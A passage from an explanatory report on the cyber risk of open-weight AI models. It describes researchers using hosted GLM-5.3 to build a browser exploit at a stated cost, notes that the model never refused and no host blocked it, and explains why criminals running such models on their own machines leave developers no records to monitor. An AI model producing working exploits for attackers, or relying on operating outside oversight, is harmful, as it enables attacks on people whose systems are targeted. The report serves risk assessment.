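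Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers had already spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier experiments, so a beginner with $1,000 could not have done the same from scratch. If the setup leaked, though, others could reuse it cheaply. The researchers spent a similar amount on Google Chrome and failed, which suggests that GLM-5.3's success depends a good deal on the target.

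The researchers used hosted copies of GLM-5.3, so the hosting companies could in principle have noticed what they were doing. No company blocked the work and the model never refused, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

### Attacks that used open-weight models

There is little public evidence of real attacks with these models. People wanted to run the phishing tool on DeepSeek, but that only shows intent. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April. Lambert's reasoning was that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed.

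By 30 October, after a wave of serious flaws and reported break-ins that people were calling "Black October", Lambert was more nervous about the claim but largely stood by it, mainly because an exploit is only one part of an attack. The Firefox exploit, for example, harms nobody until an attacker gets people to visit the page.

Lambert is right that finding an exploit is much easier to demonstrate than widespread harm, but a month or two without reported harm is weak evidence that attackers aren't using the models. Most of what is known about the misuse of Claude and ChatGPT comes from their developers, who can read suspicious sessions. Nobody has such records for a model that runs in a criminal's own data centre. Investigators would have to find traces on a victim's network or seize the attacker's machines, and even then they might not be able to identify the model, just as Google couldn't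 identify the one used for the login exploit it disclosed in May.

Reports of attacks would also take time to appear. If they took nine months, as they may have for some closed-model cases, an attack with GLM-5.3 in its first week might not become public until mid-2027.
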